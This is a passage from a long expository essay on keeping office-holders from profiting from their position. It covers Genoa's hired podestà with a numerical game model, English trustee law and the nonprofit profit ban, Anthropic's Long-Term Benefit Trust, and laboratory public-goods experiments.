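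Cowl, Walker and Shultz (2021), in *Reproductive males are effective at managing conflict in captive Sulawesi crested macaques*, studied the reverse change, in which an intact male joined a group of females, juveniles and castrated males. The group's managers moved it to a new enclosure, removed three-quarters of the castrated adult males and gave two-thirds of the females contraception, but none of this significantly reduced aggression. Aggression fell after they introduced the intact male and was still lower ten weeks later.

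Cowl and colleagues found no significant change in interventions in the five weeks after the male arrived. He may have calmed the group just by being there, as the males at Yerkes perhaps did. However, they studied only one male in one group. The group also gained an outdoor enclosure, and aggression was less frequent and less intense when the animals had more space.

Castration removes one of the main rewards of high rank, because a castrated male can't father young. It also lowers testosterone, and with it a male's aggression and dominance. If a castrated male keeps order badly, the cause could be either the lost reward or the other animals' lack of fear of him. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to remove the rewards of rank without reducing the male's power, which none of these studies did.

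## The podestà of medieval Genoa, a hired outside ruler

Medieval Genoa tried to give a ruler power without the usual rewards of ruling. Its leading families had fought for decades over who would govern. From the 1190s, the city hired a podestà, an outsider who usually served for one year as military commander, judge and chief administrator.

*On the Political Foundations of the Late Medieval Commercial Revolution* (Greif 1994) treats Genoa's political institutions as self-enforcing agreements, which last only while everyone strong enough to break them does better by keeping them. Greif's later book chapter *Building a State* describes the podestà's terms of office and models them as a game.

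### What the clans fought over

Shortly after 1096 the Genoese formed a commune, a sworn association headed by elected consuls. Two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, had the ships, men and money the commune needed for any large expedition.

Genoa grew rich on commercial privileges from foreign rulers, who granted its merchants ports, trading quarters, legal rights and lower customs duties in return for naval support or neutrality. The consuls decided where the fleet went, and their clans could profit from what it won. After the First Crusade, members of the Maneciano clan stayed in the East to govern Genoa's new possessions on the commune's behalf. They gradually diverted these possessions to themselves, refusing to pay the annual lease or hand them back. The Carmadinos, who dominated the consulate from 1123, sent the fleet west to Spain instead, though trade with the East was more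 lucrative.

The two clans kept the peace until 1154, but only because each was strong enough to deter the other. Greif argues that this standoff kept the city poorer than it could have been. Every new privilege made control of Genoa more valuable, so each clan had to spend more on towers and armed followers to stay safe. Beyond a certain point, a clan did better by refusing to help win more privileges. His main evidence is a comparison with Pisa, which had at most 60% of Genoa's population. By 1154 Pisa held privileges from Byzantium to Spain, while Genoa had far fewer. A single clan dominated Pisa, so it could enrich the city without arming a rival.

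In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa marched into Italy to reimpose his rule. Facing a common enemy, the Genoese clans shared the consulate for the first time in 49 years and won privileges all around the Mediterranean. In 1164 a civil war kept Barbarossa in Germany. With the threat gone and control of the consulate now worth much more, the clans went to war over it. They fought mainly in 1164–69 and 1189–94. The city's annals for 1190 blame "the mutual envy of the many men" who wanted to be consul.

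*Il Comune* (Filangieri, 2023) describes how severe the factional violence in Genoa became. In 1164 a consul was killed, apparently in an ambush. In 1169 the archbishop displayed the ashes of John the Baptist to persuade the factions to settle. In 1187 a consul's son murdered one of his father's colleagues.

### How Genoa came to hire an outsider

Many Italian cities had tried handing their affairs to a single administrator. The emperors also appointed podestàs, to control Italian cities on their behalf.

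Greif dates Genoa's adoption of the podestà to 1194, when Emperor Henry VI demanded ships for an attack on Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to contribute, left the commune and threatened to found a rival one. The emperor's agent then proposed an imperial podestà, which Henry meant as a means of controlling the city. The consuls accepted, and both clans joined the expedition. When the podestà died during the campaign, the Genoese chose a successor without consulting Henry. He threatened to treat them as rebels, but they went on choosing their own.

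Historians of Genoa date the first foreign podestà a little earlier. According to Orlandi (2023), in *Le magistrature e le loro curie*, the city adopted the office in 1190, and Manegoldo di Tetocio of Brescia took it up the following year. Filangieri adds that podestàs and consuls then alternated for a time. If these dates are right, the civil war continued for about three years after the first outsider arrived, so hiring one was not enough to end it.

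### The terms of office

*Building a State* is the source for most of the rules below. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) is the source for when the salary was paid.

| Term of office | Route of private benefit it closed |
|---|---|
| The podestà came from another city | Diversion to a family or clan of his own in Genoa |
| A council drawn from the city's districts chose him, and the outgoing podestà supervised the choice | A clan giving him the post in return for later favours |
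| He usually served for one year, then left with his soldiers and agreed to stay away for several years | Office rent that grows with time in power, and bribes payable after his term, such as a house in Genoa |
| He brought his own judges and soldiers, but not enough to overpower the Genoese | Seizing the city, the largest diversion of all |
| He and his relatives to the third degree could not socialise with the Genoese, marry there, buy property or do business, even for someone else | Side payments disguised as a dowry, a bargain or a partnership |
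| He moved his lodgings from quarter to quarter until the city provided special housing | Favours from the clan that dominated the quarter |
| From 1196, eight officials, one per district, took part in the administration, and larger assemblies approved major policies | Decisions that he could sell on his own authority |
| He stayed for 15 days after his term while auditors examined his conduct, and paid any fines before leaving | Diversion that had gone unnoticed during the year |
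| The city paid him a high wage at the end of a successful term | A deal with one clan, which would have no reason to pay that wage once it ruled the city |

Genoa deliberately left the podestà one private benefit, his salary. Franklin wanted an unpaid executive, but the Genoese made the post worth keeping, as Bentham later recommended. The podestà also lacked an ordinary member's share in the city's success, because he would soon leave. His material reasons for governing well were his wage, the threat of fines and the chance that a good reputation would earn him a post in one of the many other cities that hired podestàs. Genoa also had to protect its reputation, because it would soon need to hire someone else.

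### Why a weak podestà could keep the peace

The podestà had fewer soldiers than either clan. Greif's game explains how he could still deter both of them, and why his weakness helped.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, clan A has a strength of 60 and clan B a strength of 40. Ruling Genoa alone is worth 100 to either clan, while in peacetime they split the proceeds, getting 50 each. Fighting lowers each participant's payoff by 5, and the losers get nothing. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, as in the raffle-like contest model.

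Without a podestà, A would win 60% of the time. Attacking is worth 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55 to A and peace is worth 50, so A attacks.

If a podestà with a strength of 20 defends whichever clan is attacked, A would have 60 of the 120 units of strength on the field when it attacks. An attack is now worth only 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45 to A, so A prefers peace. B is weaker and would gain even less by attacking.

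This works only if B would defend itself. The podestà helps a clan only if it fights, so B gets nothing if it surrenders. If B fights alongside him, it has an even chance of keeping its 50. Fighting is therefore worth 20 on average after the cost of the war, so B would choose to fight.

The podestà must also prefer helping B to helping A. Suppose his wage is 24, paid at the end of his term if neither clan has taken over. If he joins B, he has an even chance of collecting it, so joining B is worth 0.5 × 24 − 5 = 7 to him.

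A might offer him far more to change sides, but once A rules the city, it has no reason to pay him more than he could get by fighting it. Greif assumes that the city is worth less to an outsider than to a clan, so let it be worth 40 to the podestà. If he fought A alone, he would win a quarter of the time, so fighting is worth 0.25 × 40 − 5 = 5 to him. He knows that A wouldn't keep a promise to pay him more than 5, so he sides with B. He is hard to bribe because he is too weak to force a victorious clan to keep its word.

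The timing of the wage also matters. If the city paid him in advance, he would keep the 24 whichever side he took. He would then lose 5 by defending B and gain 5 by making a deal with A, so he would take the deal.

The next table keeps everything else the same and varies his strength.

| Podestà's strength | Value to A of attacking if he defends B | Value to him of defending B | Most that A can credibly offer him | Outcome |
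|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52 | 5 | 0 | A attacks anyway |
| 20 | 45 | 7 | 5 | Peace |
| 60 | 33 | 10 | 15 | He helps A take the city |

At a strength of 5, the podestà is loyal but makes too little difference. At 60, he would be an excellent defender, but he could also make A pay him well for betraying the city, so the city would have to raise his wage above 32 to keep him loyal. At 300, he could fight both clans at once and expect to gain 25, slightly more than his wage, so he would seize Genoa for himself.

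The podestà does best if nobody fights, since he then collects the full 24. This gives him a reason to stop quarrels early. But he has no reason to cripple either clan, because the other could then easily attack it, and he might lose his wage.

### How well it worked

Genoa was at peace in 1195 for the first time in many years. Greif counts the podestà system as lasting almost 150 years, until 1339, although it came under strain well before then. No podestà ever tried to take over the city.

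The clans no longer had reason to fight over the office, because no Genoese could hold it. Pisa at first had no such rule. Its first podestà, who took office in 1190, was a count who served the emperor for nine years. The city's dominant clan then took control of the office. Pisa began to appoint outsiders only after the clan and the count's family went to war in 1237.

Whether the podestàs made better decisions is harder to establish, and the main evidence is economic. Greif estimates that Genoa's long-distance trade grew by about 3% a year between 1160 and 1191, and by at least 6% a year between 1191 and 1214. By 1314 trade was more than 46 times its 1160 level, but these figures imply that growth after 1214 averaged only about 1.6% a year, slower than under the consuls. The early surge may have been partly a recovery from civil war. Peace could also explain it, regardless of how well the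 podestàs governed.

### Other explanations for the peace

Historians have offered simpler explanations. Vito Vitale considered the podestà a professional administrator, whom Genoa hired for his skills and to limit competition for consular posts. Vitale thought the gains from cooperation kept the peace. Jacques Heers thought the podestà imposed peace by force. Greif replies to Vitale that the clans could also have gained from cooperating under the consuls, yet they fought. He replies to Heers that a podestà strong enough to subdue the clans could have made himself dictator.

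The reply to Heers is stronger than the reply to Vitale. Under the consuls, a clan that cooperated still risked a takeover of the government by its rival. Closing the office to every Genoese reduced that risk, even if the outsider never used force. Most of the terms of office would also suit an ordinary administrator whom the city wanted to keep honest. The podestà's soldiers fit Greif's account better, as does an entry in the annals for 1196 that praises the podestà for punishing rebels.

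Filangieri describes a city with more complicated politics than the one in the model. Almost ninety families held political office between 1160 and 1190. The consulate had long kept the peace by admitting new families, but eventually there were too many to absorb. Barbarossa made matters worse by dividing the city into his supporters and opponents, and rich men outside the warrior class also wanted power. Other Italian cities in similar trouble also turned to foreign podestàs, so a rivalry between two Genoese clans can't be the whole explanation.

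Greif acknowledges that he simplifies by treating each clan as a single actor, and says that smaller clans allied with the main two and sometimes led the alliance. By his figures, the Manecianos held only 18% of consular posts before 1122 and the Carmadinos 13% afterwards, so other clans could have held many of the posts. The game requires two blocs rather than two families. But if families often changed sides, a podestà would have found it harder to know how much force would tip the balance.

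Economists have criticised the method itself. Hedoin (2017) lists the main objections to explaining history with such games, including Jon Elster's criticism of their reliance on rational choice. In *Is Game Theory of Any Value for the Historical Analysis of Institutions?*, Pollock quotes Gregory Clark's review of the book containing Greif's chapter. Clark argues that the outcome in these games depends on beliefs and norms that nobody can observe, so very different explanations fit the same visible facts.

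This is a serious problem in the podestà's case. If the model is right, the clans kept the peace because they expected him to join the victim of any attack, so he rarely had to do it. Genoa would have looked much the same if the clans had kept the peace because they were busy getting rich. Some evidence could still count against the model, such as records showing that Genoa hired podestàs with large armies, paid them in advance or let them marry into local clans. The rules that Greif found were the opposite. But he built the model to explain a history he already knew, so this match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

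### How the arrangement wore out

Greif and Laitin conclude that the podestà contained the rivalry between the clans but did not eliminate it. His support could decide a conflict between them only while they were about equally strong, so each clan, to avoid falling behind, went on fortifying its quarter, recruiting followers and teaching its members to avenge its honour.

Prosperity made the balance more fragile. In the numerical example, suppose clan A's strength grows from 60 to 70. With the podestà defending B, an attack is worth 49 to A, still less than the 50 it gets from peace. If the city then doubles in wealth and a war costs no more than before, an attack is worth 103 to A and peace 100, so the podestà no longer deters it.

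The clans' feuds made public churches so dangerous that some clans asked the pope for permission to build family churches. Greif also finds that merchants retreated indoors. One notary wrote 88% of his overseas contracts in public places between 1155 and 1164, while another wrote 90% of his in private places in 1186. This change happened before the first podestà arrived, so the mistrust behind it was already there when he took office.

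New armed groups also formed. Families joined by contract into *alberghi*, artificial clans whose members took a common surname, usually that of the most powerful family. By the fifteenth century, about thirty *alberghi* dominated the city. Commoners who had grown rich from trade organised their own faction. The podestà's force could decide a fight between two equal clans, but it was less useful against changing alliances.

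In 1311 Genoa submitted to the king of Germany, hoping a strong ruler would restore order. After 1339 the podestà could no longer keep the peace, and the city had 39 revolts and civil wars over the next two centuries.

Venice also had rival clans, but it reduced what a clan could win by fighting. According to Greif and Laitin, it limited the powers of its ruler, the doge, and shared the profits of government among all the important clans. It chose each doge through ten rounds of lots and delegation, in which no family could have more than one member on any committee. Officials served short terms, and committees checked them for unlawful gains. Venice may also have started with more equal clans and abler leaders, so its rules probably weren't the only reason for its stability. But the rules gave its clans little reason to arm, while in Genoa a clan strong enough to defeat both its rival and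 the podestà could still take everything.

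## Trustees and nonprofit boards that may not profit from their office

To try to stop its podestà from profiting from his office, Genoa controlled where he lodged, whom his relatives married and when he received his wage. English courts apply a simpler rule to trustees, who legally own property but must manage it for someone else, the beneficiary. If a trustee makes an unauthorised profit from the position, the court gives that profit to the beneficiary, even if the trustee acted honestly and the beneficiary lost nothing.

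### A market lease and a textile company

The rule goes back to *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held a lease on the profits of Romford Market, near London, for a child. Before the lease expired, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because the lease covered only the market's profits, so he couldn't seize goods if the rent went unpaid, and a child couldn't make a binding promise to pay. The trustee then took the new lease for himself.

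Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child, along with the profits since the renewal, without accusing him of fraud. He conceded that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he thought beneficiaries would seldom get a renewal if trustees could take a lease for themselves whenever a landlord refused to renew it for the beneficiary.

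A trustee who gets a lease for himself if he fails to negotiate it for the trust has a reason to negotiate badly, and no judge can measure how hard he tried. Taking the lease away from him removes that reason, and the court doesn't have to decide whether he was honest.

In *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule to two men who had made a trust richer. The trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a textile company. Tom Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and Tom Phipps, one of its beneficiaries, thought the company was badly run. The trust could not buy more shares without a court's permission, and its managing trustee did not want them. The two men used their own money, and information they had obtained while representing the trust, to buy nearly all the remaining shares. They sold off some of the company's assets and made about £75,000.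 The trust made about £47,000 on the shares it already owned.

Another beneficiary, John Phipps, sued for his share of the £75,000 and won by three votes to two. The majority held that both defendants, though not trustees, had gained their information and opportunity by acting for the trust. The trustees might also have needed Boardman's advice on whether to seek permission to buy the shares, and he could hardly have given it impartially if he wanted the shares himself. Lord Upjohn dissented because he saw no real possibility of a conflict, since the trustees were never going to buy. The court allowed the two men generous payment for their work.

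### The case against so strict a rule

If Boardman had known how the case would end, he would have had little reason to risk his own money, and the trust might have missed its £47,000. In *Keech*, Lord King said the trustee should have let the lease run out, which would have left the child with nothing. The rule works well when the holder's private project competes with the beneficiary's interests, but badly when neither can gain without that project.

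John Langbein, in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005), argued that judges adopted strict rules when they had poor means of establishing facts. Courts can now demand documents and question witnesses, so he would let a trustee keep a profit if the trustee proves that the deal was in the beneficiary's best interest. Melanie Leslie replied in *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (2005) that beneficiaries are badly placed to watch trustees, who control most of the evidence, and that a weaker rule would make beneficiaries fight longer and costlier lawsuits. English judges have so far kept the strict rule. In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), the UK Supreme Court refused to let defendants keep profits that they said they could have made without breaking it.

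The rule is milder than it sounds because it usually takes away only the gain. A trustee who expects a one-in-three chance of being caught, and would then only have to return the money, can still expect to keep two-thirds of it on average. Trustees may also charge for their work if the trust deed, a statute or a court permits it.

### Organisations without an owner to pay

Nonprofit law goes further than the trustee rule by removing the residual claimant, the person who keeps whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. A nonprofit may earn a surplus and pay reasonable salaries, but it can't distribute the surplus to the people who control it, such as its directors, officers or members.

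Henry Hansmann, in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), argued that the ban on profiting from office reassures buyers who can't judge what they are getting. Someone who pays a charity to feed people abroad will probably never find out whether the food arrived. The owner of a for-profit relief company could deliver less and keep the difference. A nonprofit's managers can't legally do that, so a donor has more reason to trust them. Nursing homes and nurseries pose a similar problem, since the person who pays is often not the person who receives the care.

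Hansmann accepted that the ban has drawbacks. Managers who can't keep the savings have less reason to cut costs, and an organisation that can't sell shares in its profits finds it harder to raise money. Some economists go further and argue that a supervisor must share in the surplus to supervise well. Hansmann expected nonprofits to do best where buyers' need for protection outweighs these drawbacks.

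*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001), by Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, offers an explanation of why even a founder who wants money might give up the right to profits. In their model, the founder of a nonprofit can still take a surplus as perks, such as a pleasant office or a lighter workload, but she values a pound of perks less than a pound of cash. She therefore has less to gain by cutting quality, and customers who know this will pay her more.

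Suppose a week of good care in a nursing home costs £70 and a week of poor care costs £50. Families pay in advance, and would pay £100 for good care or £60 for poor care. Giving poor care troubles the founder as much as losing £12 would. She values perquisites at half their cost. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows the model.

| | For-profit home | Nonprofit home |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her of saving £20 on care | £20 | £10 |
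| Care she gives, since poor care troubles her by £12 | Poor | Good |
| What families pay, knowing this | £60 | £100 |
| Surplus | £10 | £30 |
| Value of the whole arrangement to her | −£2 | £15 |

The founder does better by binding herself not to take profits. The ban changes the behaviour only of founders between two extremes. One with no conscience would cut care even if she could take only perquisites, and one whose conscience would stop her cutting care for £20 would give good care without the ban.

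### How the surplus leaks out

The reassurance also depends on perquisites being a poor substitute for cash. If the founder in the example valued them at more than 60% of their cost, she would cut care in the nonprofit as well.

A high salary is the simplest way for an executive to divert a nonprofit's money. American tax law allows nonprofits to pay what is reasonable, which usually means what similar organisations pay for similar work. An executive who takes more owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if she doesn't return it. But a very high salary looks reasonable if every hospital in the city pays its director that much. Benefits such as travel and cars are harder to value, and a board that also receives them has little reason to object.

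A founder can also sell to her own nonprofit. She might own the nursing home's building through a separate company and charge the home inflated rent. The surplus then goes to her as rent, and the home reports none. Ashvin Gandhi and Andrew Olenski, in *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care* (2024), used accounts from Illinois nursing homes to estimate that roughly two-thirds of the industry's profits were hidden in overpriced rent and management fees paid to related firms. Most American nursing homes are for-profit, so the figure doesn't measure evasion of the nonprofit ban. It does show how easily an owner can hide a surplus, and a nonprofit's founder can evade the ban by doing the same.

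### Whether the ban changes how people behave

Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009), in *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, reviewed 82 studies. All statistically significant differences favoured nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The rest had mixed results. In the pooled data, nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had about 9% lower odds of pressure sores.

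These comparisons are hard to interpret because families who choose carefully may prefer nonprofit homes, and their relatives may be healthier or get more visits. *Effect of nursing home ownership on the quality of post-acute care* (Grabowski, Feng and colleagues, 2013) addressed this problem by using distance. Patients often go to the nearest suitable home after leaving hospital, and where they live largely determines whether that home is a nonprofit. Using only the differences in ownership that distance explained, the study found that patients in nonprofit homes returned to hospital less often within 30 days and recovered more of their mobility.

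Distance can't correct for selection among the people who run the homes. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, founders with more of a conscience choose nonprofit status, so good care in nonprofit homes may come from the people the ban attracts as well as from the ban itself. The distinction doesn't matter to a family choosing a home, but a government that imposed the ban on every existing home would get only the effect of the ban.

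Nursing homes that switch between nonprofit and for-profit status offer an imperfect way to separate the effect of legal status from other influences on care. In *Ownership conversions and nursing home performance* (2008), David Grabowski and David Stevenson found that homes that went from nonprofit to for-profit got worse, but that the decline began before the change. Homes that went the other way had already begun to improve before they changed. Whatever was altering the care may also have led to the change of legal status.

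Mark Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) found no sign that nonprofit hospitals were more altruistic than for-profit ones. It studied a California programme that began paying hospitals extra for treating many poor patients. Private nonprofit hospitals pursued the newly profitable patients just as for-profit hospitals did, and largely added the money to their financial reserves. Their managers couldn't keep the surplus for themselves, but they still behaved as if they wanted one. They may have valued growth, security or prestige, which they could pursue without taking any of the profit.

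### An experiment with donors' money

In *Coordinating Donations via an Intermediary*, Abraham, Corazzini and colleagues (2023) avoided selection into roles by assigning them at random. The 320 participants, mostly students at a Czech university, were in 80 groups of four.

In each of 12 rounds, every player received 55 tokens and could keep them for two points each or contribute them to any of 12 projects. If a project received at least 132 tokens, every player earned one point per token contributed to it, plus a bonus of 20 or 30 points. Otherwise, the contributions were lost. The players couldn't talk, so they risked spreading their tokens over several projects.

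The computer picked one player each round as an intermediary, and the other three could send her tokens before anyone contributed. If they sent her a total of 77, she had exactly enough to fund a project alone. Funding one with the larger bonus earned her 162 points. With no rule about what she had to pass on, keeping everything earned her 264. If she had to pass on 20% of what the others sent, keeping the rest earned her 233. At 80%, keeping the rest earned her 141, less than she got by funding the project.

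In half the groups, the intermediary also lost 20, 35 or 50 points whatever she did, like a charity that has already paid its overheads. The table shows the share of rounds in which a group funded a project.

| Share of donors' tokens she had to pass on | No overhead | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 17% |
| 20% | 31% | 33% |
| 80% | 81% | 28% |

Without overheads, the 80% rule nearly quadrupled the success rate. Donors sent an average of 33 tokens each, compared with 14 without the rule. This is good evidence for Hansmann's claim about reassurance, but weaker evidence that intermediaries became more conscientious, because much of the improvement came from donors' willingness to use them. The software also enforced the rule perfectly, which no charity regulator can do.

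The overhead didn't change what the intermediary could gain by diverting money, yet it removed most of the rule's benefit. The same thing happened when Abraham and colleagues made the overhead very small, and donors reacted badly to it even when the intermediary had to pass on everything and so could not divert any money. Abraham and colleagues suggest that donors trusted an intermediary less once she was worse off than they were. If that is right, an office that costs its holder money, like that of Franklin's high sheriffs, could make other people more suspicious of the holder.

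### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has given control of most of its board to people with no financial stake in the company. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the IPO, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The Trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing and carries no vote on general matters, but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that this majority is now four of seven. The seven founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1% of the general vote, enough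 to elect the other three. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which the Trust would elect one of five directors at first and three eventually.

According to the filing, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the Trust's trustees have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice.

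凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report that relays TechCrunch, describes a limit on the Trust's power over one of its four directors. If the Trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees, but exempts companies that a single body controls. Because the Trust controls Anthropic's board, the exemption allows Amodei, a founder, to serve on a committee that can check the Trust.

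Zinner reports that the trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and one vacancy among the five places: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

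This method keeps outsiders from buying or campaigning for a seat. But a trustee who wants another year needs the support of colleagues, which could discourage dissent. Trustees have this motive even though they hold no equity, and the position still carries prestige.

When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) argued that trustees can act as a check on the company because they are independent of its managers and investors and own none of its equity. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), found the arrangement interesting but called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also noted that the founders helped select the first trustees. This could have protected the company's mission, or made the trustees less independent.

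Other critics have complained about secrecy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article from shortly before the filing, called the Trust opaque and said its terms were undisclosed. That month, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might oblige the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

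Critics also doubt that the Trust would win a serious dispute. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's, but noted that a large enough majority of investors could terminate the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Trustees with no stake in the company may be impartial and still lack expertise on dangerous AI.

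OpenAI had such a dispute in November 2023, when its board, whose independent directors held no equity, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Stokel-Walker recounts how employees revolted and investors applied pressure until Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Their seats were worth little money to them, but their decision affected the wealth of many other people. Like the club member who wanted tennis courts, those people cared about what the directors would decide, and barring directors from profit does not make their decisions less valuable to others.

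Anthropic's trustees could face the same pressure with larger sums at stake. Their formal position will improve if the founders leave. Lichtenberg explains that the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have been left in their joint company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

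## Laboratory groups in which one person divides the common product

Podestàs and trustees worked under many rules at once, so it is hard to tell what effect any one rule had. Laboratory experiments can change one rule at a time. Most of them assign the role at random, so they show how a holder behaves but not how hard people would compete for the role.

### Kings who may take everything

In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) put 280 American students into 70 groups of four, and each group played one game once. The basic version is a public goods game in which each player has $10 and the experimenter triples whatever the group pays into a fund. Each player receives 75 cents for every dollar anyone contributes. The group earns $40 if nobody contributes and $120 if everyone contributes everything.

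In the boss version, three players move first, and the fourth sees their contributions before choosing her own, but she can't take any of what they paid in. A king also moves last, and he may take any part of the fund, though every $3 he takes adds only $1 to his own money. If the other three each pay in $10, the fund holds $90 after tripling, and a king who takes all of it gains $30.

| King's choice | King gets | Each other player gets | Group total |
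|---|---|---|---|
| Pays in his own $10 | $30 | $30 | $120 |
| Pays in nothing | $32.50 | $22.50 | $100 |
| Takes the whole fund | $40 | $0 | $40 |

By emptying the fund instead of merely paying in nothing, he gains $7.50 and costs the others $67.50.

Cox and colleagues also ran each version as a common-pool game with the same possible payoffs. The fund starts with $120. An ordinary player may remove up to $30 from it and again receives $1 for every $3 removed. The king may take whatever the others leave.

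In the contribution game, bosses added an average of $10.62 to the fund, counted after tripling, and kings took an average of 63 cents. In the common-pool game, kings took an average of $18.16 more than the $30 an ordinary player could take. Together with the other players' choices, these averages imply that groups earned about $80 under a boss who contributed, $71 under a king in the contribution game and $55 under a king in the common-pool game.

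Comparing bosses with kings nearly isolates the effect of the private stake, since both move last but only the king can take. The difference in the final size of the fund was clear in the common-pool game, but in the contribution game it could have been chance (p = 0.11). Each game had only seven or eight groups with a boss. Cox and colleagues also doubled the number of groups with a king after seeing a striking early result, which makes the significance tests somewhat less reliable.

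The other players contributed significantly less under a king than in groups where everyone moved at the same time, but not significantly less than under a boss. They may therefore have contributed less partly because they had to move first.

Kings behaved much worse in the common-pool game, although the others left them almost as much money. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity, since the others build up the fund with their own money in the contribution game but have already taken money from it when the king decides in the common-pool game.

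Camera, Charness and colleagues (2025) gave the holder a starker choice in *The Dictatorial Public Goods Game*. In their experiment, 180 students at Chapman University played in 45 groups of four. In each of the 15 rounds of the main part, the computer picked an administrator after everyone had contributed. She could double the pot and share it equally, or keep it undoubled for herself. With 40 tokens in the pot, sharing gives each player 20, and keeping it gives her 40 and the others nothing. In 15 control groups, the computer always shared the pot.

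Groups with an administrator were less efficient than the control groups. Administrators were less likely to keep a large pot than a small one, even though a large pot is more tempting. Players contributed more after a round in which the administrator had shared. Camera and colleagues think the players were building trust. The pattern could also have arisen because some groups had more generous people in them.

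Administrators also shared more often when the instructions described keeping the pot as the default and sharing as a departure from it, though this difference shrank over the rounds.

The control groups differ from the others only in that nobody can keep the pot, which leaves the administrator with nothing to decide. The experiment measures the damage that diversion does, but it can't show whether an administrator with no private stake makes good decisions.

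### One contribution for everyone, or an exemption for oneself

In *Of Coordinators and Dictators*, Fleiß and Palan (2013) gave the role's holder real authority in both conditions and varied only whether she could favour herself. Among these experiments, theirs is the cleanest test of the effect of a private stake.

The experiment involved 132 people in 11 sessions of 12 at the University of Graz. In every round, each person received 20 tokens and chose between two groups. Members of the voluntary group decided their own contributions. In the other group, the computer picked one member at random to decide for everyone. In four sessions, this member was a "coordinator", who set one contribution for everyone, including herself. In the other seven, she was a "dictator", who set one contribution for the others and a separate one for herself. Members of both groups each received 1.6 times their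 group's average contribution, whatever the group's size.

Each session had two blocks of ten rounds. The table gives the average for the first block and then the second. The earnings follow from the average contributions.

| | Coordinator's group | Dictator's group |
|---|---|---|
| Members, out of 12 | 9.4, then 10.0 | 9.1, then 10.2 |
| Contribution set for the others | 18.0, then 19.0 | 18.3, then 19.4 |
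| Holder's own contribution | 18.0, then 19.0 | 10.4, then 10.2 |
| Earnings of the others | 30.8, then 31.4 | 29.6, then 30.2 |
| Holder's earnings | 30.8, then 31.4 | 37.4, then 39.4 |

Members of the voluntary groups contributed only 7 to 9 tokens and earned 24 to 25.

Dictators demanded as much from the others as coordinators did. Dictators also benefit from other people's contributions, so even a selfish one has no reason to set them too low. The two roles differed in who contributed. Dictators made everyone, including themselves, contribute everything in 41% of rounds, but in 26% they made the others contribute everything and gave nothing themselves.

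Unlike a king, who profits by shrinking the fund, a dictator profits by leaving her share of the work to others. The private benefit in this experiment made the outcome less fair but hardly less efficient.

Dictators who contributed nothing also didn't deter people much from joining. In a group of ten, a member earns 32 if the dictator contributes fully and 28.8 if she contributes nothing, which is still well above what the voluntary groups earned. When Fleiß and Palan controlled for what had happened in the previous round, they found that people were less likely to join the dictator's group, but the evidence is weak (significant only at the 10% level).

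In 15% of rounds, coordinators set contributions below the full amount, even though full contributions would have earned the most for everyone, including the coordinator. Fleiß and Palan suggest confusion, boredom or spite as reasons, though coordinators who did this scored no lower on a test of concern for others. A coordinator whose interests match the group's may still fail to work out what those interests are.

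A programming error affected four of the dictator sessions, and a server crash ended another early. Fleiß and Palan checked the results against the two unaffected sessions and found no material change.

### Allocators who pay themselves

In *The Team Allocator Game*, Karakostas, Kocher and colleagues (2021) let one team member, the allocator, divide the pool as she liked, including to herself. A dictator in Graz could excuse herself from contributing, but the pool was still divided equally. In the main allocator experiment, 144 students in Munich played in teams of four for ten rounds. Each student received 20 points per round, and contributions to the pool were multiplied by 1.6. In half of the teams, the computer picked one member to be the allocator for all ten rounds. The other teams shared the pool equally.

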